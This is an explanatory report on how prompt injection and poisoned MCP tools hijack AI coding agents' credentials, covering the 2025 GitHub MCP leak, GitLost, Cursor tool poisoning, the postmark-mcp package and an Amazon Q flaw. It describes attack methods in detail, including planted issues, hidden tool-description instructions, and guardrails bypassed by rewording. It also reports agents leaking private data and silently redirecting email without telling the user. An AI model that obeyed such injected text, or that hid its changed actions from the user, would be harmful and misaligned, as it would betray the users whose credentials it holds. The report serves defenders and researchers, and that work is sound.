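# Hijacking of AI agents' credentials through prompt injection and poisoned tools

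## How an agent comes to hold credentials, and how outside text can direct their use

An AI agent is a language model that a program equips with tools and runs in a loop, so that it can act as well as produce text. Software teams use agents to fix bugs, sort user reports, review proposed changes and look things up in production databases. Most of this work requires logging in to systems, so the agent needs credentials, which are the tokens, keys and passwords that let their holder act on a system. Much of what an agent reads while working comes from outsiders. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as instructions. If the model can use credentials, the outsider gains some control over them, often without seeing them.

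Researchers and attackers publicly demonstrated several times during 2025 and 2026 that outside text can direct how an agent uses its credentials. The affected products included an Amazon coding assistant, an open-source coding agent called Cline, and the software that connects agents to GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. The cases differ in who could write what text and which credential was accessible.

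### The agent loop and its logins

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. The harness carries out any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

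The model only writes text. Other programs open the network connections and present the tokens, so a model can use a token that never appears in its prompt. An agent therefore "holds" access to whatever the programs it can use are able to log in to.

On a developer's own machine, an agent can usually access whatever the developer can log in to. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can do anything at the command line that its user can. Developers often keep cloud profiles on their machines, which are small files with the keys that command-line tools use to reach a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A command uses those keys in the same way whether the agent or the developer runs it. Before taking risky actions, Claude Code asks the user or has a classifier review them, but these checks don't remove the keys from the machine.

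An agent can also get credentials through MCP servers, which are programs that offer it tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Someone who wants an agent to work on GitHub can connect GitHub's MCP server to their own account, typically with a personal token. The agent then makes tool calls under that person's name, with access to every resource and action the token allows. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox for its own command tool does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

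Agents also run with nobody at the keyboard, inside the automated machinery of a software project.

### Issues, pull requests, workflows and registries

A GitHub project is stored in a repository, which can be private or public. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally open an issue, which is a bug report or request with a free-text title and body. Outsiders can also open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code and has its own description. They can do both without the maintainers' trust, but merging a pull request changes the project itself, so it requires permission to change the repository (write access), which maintainers grant to few people.

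GitHub can also run automated jobs, called workflows, for a project. *Understanding GitHub Actions* lists a new issue and a new pull request among the events that can start one. The workflows that test, package and release software make up the project's build pipeline. Many of these workflows have to log in to a service, so maintainers can store credentials as secrets, which workflows can use but readers of the repository cannot see.

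GitHub also issues a token for each job. According to GitHub's *Authentication in a workflow*, the token works only on the workflow's repository and expires when the job ends or after 24 hours at most. Third-party components in a workflow can access this token even if the workflow never passes it to them, so GitHub advises maintainers to restrict its permissions. A secret that a maintainer stores by hand keeps the scope and lifetime it was created with, which may be far broader and longer.

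Programmers usually publish finished software to a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript, from which other programmers install it. Marketplaces for code editor extensions work much the same way. To release a new version, a project presents a publish token, and the registry offers that version to everyone who installs or updates the package. If the project lets an agent read bug reports inside the build pipeline that makes its releases, text written by strangers enters the same pipeline that uses the publish token.

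### An assistant that sorts issues

Suppose a project receives forty new issues a day, and its maintainers want help sorting them. GitHub's *Trigger a workflow* describes a simple workflow that labels each issue when someone opens it, using a personal token from the project's secrets. Adding a language model lets the label depend on the issue's content. The model reads the title and body, chooses "bug", "question" or "urgent", calls the labeling tool, reads the confirmation and stops.

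Now someone reports a typo in the documentation and adds a line asking whichever assistant handles the queue to mark the report as urgent. The assistant may well comply. If it does, a person with no right to set labels has set one, even though the token was valid and the workflow and tool worked as intended. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives inside content that the agent reads for its task.

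The imagined token can only add labels, so the only damage here is a mislabeled typo report. Cline's maintainers used an agent for the same kind of job but gave it far more access. In *Clinejection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) relays an account of an attack that began with an issue title and reached the project's releases.

### One stream of text

Developers tell the model to treat issues as data and never as orders, and model makers train it to do so. In Bolin's account, each item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model receives all the items, including their role markers, as one sequence. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the ranking as a training objective that the architecture does not guarantee. Ye, Cui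 and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal states and found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, a visitor who types database commands can get the database to run them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database cannot interpret it as one. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so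 far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. He gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks.

A mathematical version of the argument appeared in June 2026. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, imagine an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

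P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error. At the model's input the overlap is certain, since the word "the" becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where the surrounding text has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and point to known attacks in support. That is a plausible assumption, though it carries a good deal of the weight.

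The theorem built on this rules out a perfect guarantee within the model. It does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to designs in which a separate program with its own rules decides which tool calls go through. The property it shows to be unattainable is also fairly modest. It requires only that decisions such as calling a tool stay the same when an outsider encodes the same content differently, so a model could have it and still follow a plainly worded request in a bug report.

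In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that cleanly separating instructions from outside text would be desirable, because real work depends on what other people write. An email may say that the department head has approved a refund. The agent should act on this if it is true, but the same sentence is an attack if it is false. The two researchers argue informally that an agent without independent evidence cannot tell which it is, so any fixed rule will let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests. In one of their experiments, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming an authorization that the user had not given. Two of Meta's injection detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The issue sorter faces the same difficulty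 whenever someone writes in a report that the maintainers have already agreed it is urgent.

Evidence on how often injections succeed in practice is mixed. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarizes a study in which Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Newer systems appear much stronger. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models with a classifier checking their actions. Willison (2026) welcomed the result, asked for more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such check could catch malicious third-party software that looks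 ordinary. Even if the 720 attempts were independent of one another, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 percent, which may be enough for an attacker who can file issues all day.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this kind of problem a confused deputy, after Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

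That user never had permission to write to the billing file. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with the company's reference and the debugging output with the user's. A user without access to the billing file would have no reference to that file to give the compiler.

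That remedy works because the compiler's code distinguishes between its two outputs. The issue sorter also has two sources, the maintainers' token and the stranger's text, but the model composes its tool call from everything in the prompt, and the finished call does not record whose request it carries out. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to plan for the failure by reducing its likelihood and its impact. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

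### Theft and misuse, outside text and poisoned tools

Reports of these incidents often use "stolen credentials" for two different outcomes. One is outright theft, in which the attacker obtains the token or key itself and can use it from another machine until it expires or someone revokes it. Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor used text on a web page to make the agent in Google's Antigravity code editor collect AWS keys from a developer's workspace and send them out. Google already listed such leaks among the known issues it was working to fix.

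In the other outcome, the agent keeps the credential and uses it on the attacker's behalf, as Hardy's compiler did and the issue sorter does. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a more serious example, in which an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server copied private information into a public pull request without revealing the token.

Stealing a credential and misusing it through the agent call for different responses. If an attacker steals a credential, the owner can revoke it and search the logs for activity from unfamiliar places. When the agent itself is made to misuse the credential, the logs show the usual account on the usual machine, and any replacement token goes to the same agent. A thief also escapes the agent's constraints, such as approval prompts, network limits and the model's refusals, and is limited only by the credential's scope and lifetime. Misuse can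 also lead to theft, when an agent uses a weak credential in a way that exposes a stronger one.

Attackers also have two ways to reach an agent. The first is through text written by an outsider and fetched by a legitimate tool, as in the issue sorter and the GitHub demonstration. Invariant Labs stressed that its attack needed no compromised tool and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server alone. The second is through a poisoned tool, one whose description, output or code somebody has made to serve an attacker. Removing a poisoned tool ends that attack, but an issue sorter cannot work without tools that read outside text.

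### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule of thumb for spotting dangerous combinations, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The third is easy to overlook because almost any web request can carry data, even one that loads an image. Companies that fixed such flaws in their own products mostly did so by blocking the outbound route. Users who combine tools from several makers can give an agent all three without noticing, and Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's MCP server supplied all three on its own.

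The trifecta covers only data leaks. Willison later called this its one problem, since an injected instruction can do harm without moving any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third part to cover any agent that can "change state or communicate externally". The wider wording matters for the issue sorter, which has no private data to leak when it works on a public repository with a token limited to managing issues. If that token allows deletion, a stranger's text could still lead the sorter to delete the whole queue, much as the compiler destroyed Tymshare's billing records without disclosing them.

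## Private repositories exposed through GitHub's MCP server, May 2025

The imagined issue sorter had a token for a single public repository, but a developer who connects an agent to a personal GitHub account may give it a token that covers private repositories too. On May 26, 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could file an issue that got such an agent to publish private information.

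### The demonstration

The two researchers used demo repositories under a single GitHub account. One was public and held a simple Pacman game. Several others were private and held personal projects and sensitive details about the account's user. They ran Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, and connected it to the account through GitHub's MCP server, so one credential gave the agent access to both the public and private repositories.

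They then planted an issue containing instructions in the Pacman repository, where anyone with a GitHub account could have filed it. When the owner made a routine request for Claude to look at the repository's open issues, Claude read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It read from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one that revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

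The attacker reaches the agent only through the issue. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner published the full trace of the conversation, so there is little doubt that the attack worked, but they gave no success rate and reported no real victims. They described their injection as relatively simple and said that many off-the-shelf detectors fail to catch it.

### Why the researchers blamed the architecture

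Invariant Labs announced a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but the researchers had found no bug in the server's code. Each component worked as intended, and the harm came from the order in which the agent used them. GitHub let a stranger file an issue, as public projects generally want. The server returned the issue's text when the agent requested it. The token allowed the agent to read the owner's private repositories and open pull requests.

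Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call this a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. A check that considers each call separately can easily miss such a flow, because coding agents routinely list issues, read files and open pull requests. The researchers argued that any agent using the server was exposed, whatever its model, and that protection therefore had to come from the system around the agent.

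They are right in general that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, but they understate what a server can do. A server can block text written by strangers, and GitHub later added that option.

### The pull request as the way out

To steal private data through an agent, an attacker must get the agent to read the data and then receive the contents. In the demonstration, the agent's ability to open a pull request was enough for the second step. Anyone can see a pull request on a public repository as soon as it is opened, so the attacker did not need a maintainer to merge or even look at it.

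The pull request was the outbound route in Willison's lethal trifecta, though developers may not think of one as a way to send data. The data went through GitHub, the one service the agent had to reach to work, so a firewall that allowed connections only to GitHub would not have blocked it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of a later product, names issues, pull requests and comments as places where a hijacked agent could put stolen secrets.

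With a read-only token, Claude could still have loaded the private details into its conversation, but it could not have published them on GitHub. An agent with other tools might have been able to leak them another way.

### The approval prompt

As a safeguard, Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call. An attentive owner who had asked about issues in a Pacman game would therefore have seen requests to read unrelated private repositories, then a request to publish something.

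Invariant Labs replied that many users already choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. It gave no figures, but the claim fits the wider problem of approval fatigue, in which people who must confirm many routine actions stop reading the approval prompts. Its demonstration therefore applies most directly to users who have turned those prompts off. It doesn't show how often users who still had them on would have approved the calls that exposed private data.

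### One repository per session, or a narrower token

Willison wrote at the time that he did not know the best fix, and advised people experimenting with MCP to be very careful. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls and raises a violation if they differ. In the demonstration, the agent began in the Pacman repository, so this rule would have stopped it when it first tried to access a private repository, however persuasive the issue was.

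The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans repositories, such as changing a shared library and then updating a program that uses it. It covers only the tool calls that its author has listed, so it would not protect private data that the agent obtained from a local disk or another service. It does not prevent damage within the one permitted repository either.

Invariant Labs sold a product for this problem. The example rule runs in its Guardrails software, and it suggested using its scanner for continuous monitoring, its other main recommendation. Others could check the demonstration, so this commercial interest does not weaken it. The interest matters more for the researchers' claim that ordinary token permissions are often too rigid and that a dynamic layer such as Guardrails works better. A token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the same leak without another product.

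Narrow tokens take more work to manage. GitHub lets users create tokens for selected repositories, but someone has to choose the repositories and probably replace the token when the task changes. If a task needs both a public and a private repository, its token has to cover both, and the original problem remains for that task.

### What GitHub changed in the server

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning agents' tool calls to public repositories through the hosted version of its MCP server. If the scanner recognizes a secret in a call, the server blocks the call and gives the user a link to override the block. This protection is now on by default for public repositories. It can prevent a serious escalation, because anyone who finds a token in a public pull request could use it to act on the systems it gives access to.

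Secret detection would not have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Scanners can recognize many credentials because services issue tokens with fixed prefixes and lengths. The leaked data included a salary and a plan to move abroad, which have no such format. They were private because of where the agent had found them, and a scanner that examines only the outgoing text cannot detect that. When GitHub launched its secret detection feature, it warned that the feature would not stop leaks of other kinds of data, or leaks through channels it did not scan.

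In December, GitHub (2025) changed the server to remove invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default, which makes it harder to show an agent something that a human reader cannot see. Instructions written in visible text still reach the agent. The same release let users choose exactly which tools the server offers and combine this with an existing read-only mode.

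The release also introduced lockdown mode, an optional setting for public repositories that withholds issues, pull requests and comments whose authors lack push (write) access. GitHub says the setting is meant to keep untrusted users from hijacking an agent through what they write. Lockdown mode would have kept the planted issue from Claude, but it would also have withheld all genuine bug reports from outsiders, which are often why people point an agent at a public project's issues.

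The setting depends on the server correctly determining who has push access, and the server sometimes got this wrong. The security company Aikido lists faulty authorization checks that could let an outsider's content past the filter; GitHub fixed them in version 1.0.3. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes a second flaw, which affected versions up to 1.1.1. When several people used the same running server, it checked permissions with the first user's credentials, no matter who made the request.

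Two smaller changes followed in 2026. In January, GitHub (2026) made the server hide tools that the user's token has no permission to use, which makes narrow tokens more convenient but does not reduce the permissions of a broad one. In June, the server began creating private repositories instead of public ones when an agent does not specify their visibility (SamMorrowDrums, *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, 2026). This guards mainly against accidents.

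### GitLost, July 2026

Just over a year after the Invariant demonstration, Sasi Levi reported a similar leak in a newer GitHub product in *GitLost*. Levi leads research at Noma Security, another company that sells controls for agents. The product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, has been available as a preview since February 2026. A team describes an automated job in plain prose, and GitHub's software turns the description into a workflow in which an agent reads issues, calls tools and responds.

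The test workflow started whenever an issue was assigned to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. The researchers filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched the READMEs (introductory files) of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment.

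Noma deliberately kept the damage small. It used its own repositories, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes, and the private README contained only a title and a few words of description, according to mcp.directory's *GitLost*. But the comment could have included anything else the agent's credential allowed it to read.

Both attacks began with an issue in a public repository, used an agent that could also read private ones, and ended with a public post on GitHub. In 2025, the owner had to ask the agent to look at the issues, and Claude Desktop's default settings let the owner refuse each call. The newer agent started by itself, and no human approved its actions, as SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports. The attacker needed the issue to be assigned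 to trigger the agent, but Levi found that other triggers also worked.

GitHub had also separated reading from writing. According to mcp.directory, the agent read repositories through GitHub's MCP server with a read-only token. It could not post directly, so it proposed a comment that a separate job published with its own permissions. A read-only token would have prevented the pull request in 2025, but it made no difference here because another component did the publishing. The workflow's rules limited the agent to adding a comment but did not check whether the comment contained text from a private repository.

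In the new product, GitHub also ran the agent in an isolated container with restricted internet access, but this could not stop a leak through a permitted comment. The product also had guardrails against requests of this kind, but Levi got past them after repeated attempts by slightly changing the wording. Levi says the model reframed its answer when it should have refused, while mcp.directory attributes the failure to a separate job that scans proposed output for threats. Expert Insights identifies the agent as GitHub's Copilot, whereas mcp.directory reproduces workflow settings that name Claude Opus 4.6. One success after an unstated number of attempts shows that the guardrails could fail, but not how often they do.

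### Whose fault was it?

Several developers objected, on the test issue itself, that the researchers had created the weakness by giving the agent an overly broad token. The facts partly support them. According to GitHub, an agent in these workflows can by default read only its own repository and public ones. Someone has to create an additional credential and add it to the workflow before the agent can access other private repositories. Expert Insights similarly describes GitLost as a combination of excessive permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could get past with the right wording.

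In reply, mcp.directory argues that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it is testing, and that it is more useful to ask how many organizations have set up the same conditions by accident. It guesses that some have, but has no count. GitHub's settings make the mistake fairly easy. A maintainer can list the repositories that the agent may read, but if the list is missing, the agent can read everything the token covers. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a short list can limit an agent that has a broad token, but no setting can give the agent more access than the token allows.

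The result is somewhat puzzling because another default should have kept a stranger's issue from reaching the agent through its GitHub tools. In March 2026 GitHub replaced the automatic use of lockdown mode in Agentic Workflows with a filter based on how far the project trusts each author (GitHub, *Weekly Update*, 2026). GitHub says that on public repositories the filter normally passes on issues only from owners, members and collaborators, though a maintainer can configure labels that admit individual issues from others. According to mcp.directory, the filter was active when the attack succeeded, but the site does not explain how the issue got past it. If the researchers used an account that the repository already trusted, the filter would have let the issue through, and GitLost would be weaker evidence about what a stranger can do.

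The filter has the same drawback as lockdown mode, although maintainers can adjust it more finely. For workflows that sort community reports, GitHub suggests a lower threshold that admits outside contributors but excludes people with no history in the project. For spam detection, it suggests no threshold, provided someone reviews the results before they take effect.

### GitHub's response

Noma informed GitHub before publishing. In July 2026 The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that there was no code fix, and that GitHub had not added a note Noma had proposed for its documentation, warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site.

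According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma advised giving agents only the permissions they need, restricting what they can post publicly, and cleaning or isolating user input before it reaches the model's instructions. The first two measures still work when an injection succeeds. Isolating the input is harder, for the reasons David C gave when he compared prompt injection with SQL injection.

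A commenter quoted by mcp.directory suggested a stricter principle, that an agent answering a member of the public should have no permission that this person lacks. This would have stopped GitLost, since whoever filed the issue had no right to read the private repository. The principle is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. However, the agent could no longer use internal code or documents when answering an outsider, and teams may have given it broad access for that purpose.

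GitHub has since documented default limits on data moving from private repositories to public places, a control aimed more directly at this kind of leak. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on July 12, six days after Levi's report, lets maintainers opt out of these limits. The specification for the program that connects agents to their tools already defined them, so the timing alone does not show that GitLost prompted the change. The limits depend on where data comes from and where it is going, so in principle they can stop a salary or a README as well as a token. Maintainers can lift them for an entire workflow with one setting, unless they compile the workflow in strict mode, which rejects the blanket exemption but still allows exemptions for individual MCP servers.

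## Tools and extensions that carry the attack themselves

In both GitHub cases, a legitimate tool fetched text that a stranger had written. An attacker who supplies or tampers with a tool doesn't have to wait for an agent to find planted text. The tool's description can contain instructions to the model, its code can misuse the access the user gave it, and its configuration can start a program the user never approved. Malicious code works no matter how well the model resists prompt injection, because it doesn't depend on the model following injected instructions.

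### Instructions in a tool's description

An MCP server describes each of its tools in ordinary language, and the agent's harness copies these descriptions into the prompt. On April 1, 2025, eight weeks before the GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* showed that whoever runs the server can put instructions in the descriptions. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who wrote it, called this tool poisoning. Users are unlikely to notice because many programs show them only a simplified description, while the model receives the full text.

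The two researchers tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They gave the agent a tool that supposedly just added two numbers. Hidden text in the tool's description led the agent to read two files on the developer's machine and send their contents to the malicious server as an extra input to the tool. One file held the settings for the developer's other MCP servers, which often include credentials for those servers. The other was a private SSH key, which can be used to log in to other computers.

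Cursor displayed a confirmation dialog for the call, but the dialog did not show the full input even when expanded, so the user could not see the SSH key. Even a user who read every confirmation dialog could have approved the theft, whereas an attentive owner could have caught the GitHub attack.

In a second experiment, the agent also had a trusted email tool from another server. The poisoned description of the adding tool made the agent send every email to the researchers' address, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the agent did not mention the change. The adding tool never had to run, because the descriptions from all connected servers enter the same prompt. One malicious server can therefore control how the agent uses credentials that the user gave to another server.

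A server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it, so reviewing the tool at installation is not enough either. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, restricting the flow of data between servers, and pinning each tool with a checksum, a short value computed from its content that changes whenever the content does. Both experiments were demonstrations, and the company reported no victims.

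### From MCPTox to the tests of 2026

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often tool descriptions containing hidden instructions work as attacks. It used 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. The success rate averaged 36.5 percent across 20 model configurations, ranging from 5.1 percent for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with reasoning off to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

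The models almost never recognized the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3 percent of cases. When attacks failed, the model had usually just ignored the instruction. The most successful type of attack altered one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attributed to better instruction-following. Turning on reasoning in the smallest Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 percent.

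That pattern no longer holds for the strongest models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in July 2026. They repeated the tests in eleven agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) and once more with OpenAI's programming interface and no framework. Each agent received a harmless task, a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. They recorded the agent's tool calls and ran a stand-in for the attacker's server to see what arrived.

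Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the runs that produced a result, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The two studies' tests were too different for the fall from o1-mini's 72.8 percent to Fable 5's 0.4 percent to be a measure of progress. DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both studies, scored 70.9 percent in the first and 3.6 percent in the second. Comparisons within the 2026 study are more reliable. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, and Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals over 530 runs. Mistral's newer large model did much worse than its predecessor, so newer models are not always more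 resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli think differences in safety training between providers are the most likely explanation.

The overall rate counts agents that acted on the hidden instructions, whether or not anything leaked. The planted secret reached the stand-in server in 255 runs, or 2.8 percent of those with a result. This figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built not to send any data onward.

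The low scores also call for caution because the scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model as a determined attacker would. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 also identified the text as a prompt injection but followed it anyway.

Better models also help less when the attack does not depend on how a tool is described. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested WebMCP, a related system in which web pages offer tools to an agent. Attacks that exploited how pages register their tools still succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time with newer models. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions succeeded at most 59 percent of the time on average, and mostly less often than with older models.

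### Who should check the descriptions?

A framework could inspect tool descriptions before the model reads them, but Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of all eleven frameworks and found none that did. In nine of their twelve setups, between 23.4 and 26.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Two frameworks had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6 percent, does not allow two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool. AG2, at 4.6 percent, rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required.

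The researchers sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on exactly what a server provides. The maintainers of the MCP development kit said the application that runs the agent should review tool calls. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that its documentation describes these servers as trusted. The company behind the Haystack framework took a similar view but promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

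Microsoft's argument is fairly strong for a server that runs on the user's own machine, because anyone who can write a malicious description for it can usually also add malicious code, which works more reliably. The argument is weaker for a remote server, which has no direct access to the user's files or other accounts. A poisoned description may get the agent to hand them over, and a user who trusts a company to supply weather forecasts may not trust it with an SSH key.

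Automatically checking tool descriptions helps only somewhat. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for suspicious wording, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some of the attacks it missed were in a tool's output rather than its description.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email through Postmark, was sending copies of its users' emails to its developer. The developer, who had no connection to the official version, had taken the code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name.

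The first 15 versions of the copycat Postmark MCP package worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every outgoing email. The agent wrote an ordinary message and called the mail tool, which reported that the message had been sent. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the new line as telling agents to make the copy, but on Koi's account the package's own code added the address, and the agent could not see it. There was no prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hidden instruction would not have stopped the attack.

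A narrower credential would not have helped much either, because the tool needed permission to send email and used that permission to steal the messages. Users who had pinned their installation to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the malicious line until they updated. Business email often contains password resets and access keys, so a copy of someone's outgoing mail can give a thief access to other systems.

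This was a real attack on users, but its size is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, and estimated that the attack affected about 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It named no victims. Paubox reported that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total before its removal. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, since one team may download a package many times and never run it.

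ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. These dates also suggest a shorter history than Koi's article implies, since Koi warns of tools that remain legitimate for months before turning malicious. If the dates are right, users had two days to come to trust the package, and much of their trust probably came from Postmark's name.

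When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept running. Koi advised users to uninstall the package and replace any credentials they had sent by email. Like Invariant Labs, Koi sells a product for this problem, and it promotes that product at the end of its article, but others could check the malicious line themselves. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version and method.

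### Amazon Q and the tools defined by a project

Users chose to install postmark-mcp, but Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, could start MCP servers that its users had never chosen. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found this flaw, CVE-2026-12957, in April 2026. It is separate from the July 2025 compromise of the same product, when an outsider got a destructive prompt into an official release.

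A configuration file specifies how to start an MCP server on a developer's machine. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, the Amazon Q extension for VS Code looked for such a file in whatever project the developer had open and started the programs listed there without asking. Anyone who could get a developer to open a project containing a malicious configuration file could therefore run code on that developer's computer. Wiz suggests several ways to do this, including a malicious pull request to a popular project and a coding exercise in a fake job interview.

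The new program also inherited the developer's environment, the settings a program receives from the one that starts it. For people who work with cloud services, these often include AWS keys, login tokens and access to SSH keys. In Wiz's test, the planted program used the developer's active AWS session to look up the account's identity and sent the answer to an outside server. Wiz did not take over an account, but the program could have used the session for anything else the developer was allowed to do.

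Wiz and Amazon disagree about how much the developer had to do. Wiz says the extension did not check whether the user trusted the project. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) says the attack worked only if the user trusted the project when prompted, and The Hacker News (2026) also includes that step. The prompt may not have made the attack much harder, because VS Code asks a general question about the whole folder, and a developer who has just downloaded a project to work on it has an obvious reason to say yes. The developer may do so without knowing about the programs in the configuration file.

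The faulty code was in Language Servers for AWS, a component shared by the Amazon Q plugins for several editors. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.65.0 of the component. Version 1.69.0 also fixed a second flaw, CVE-2026-12958, which concerned links leading to files outside the project. The bulletin covers both flaws together and lists these products as affected:

| Product | Affected versions |
|---|---|
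| Language Servers for AWS | before 1.69.0 |
| Amazon Q Developer for VS Code | before 2.20 |
| Amazon Q Developer for JetBrains | before 4.3 |
| Amazon Q Developer for Eclipse | before 2.7.4 |
| AWS Toolkit with Amazon Q for Visual Studio | before 1.94.0.0 |

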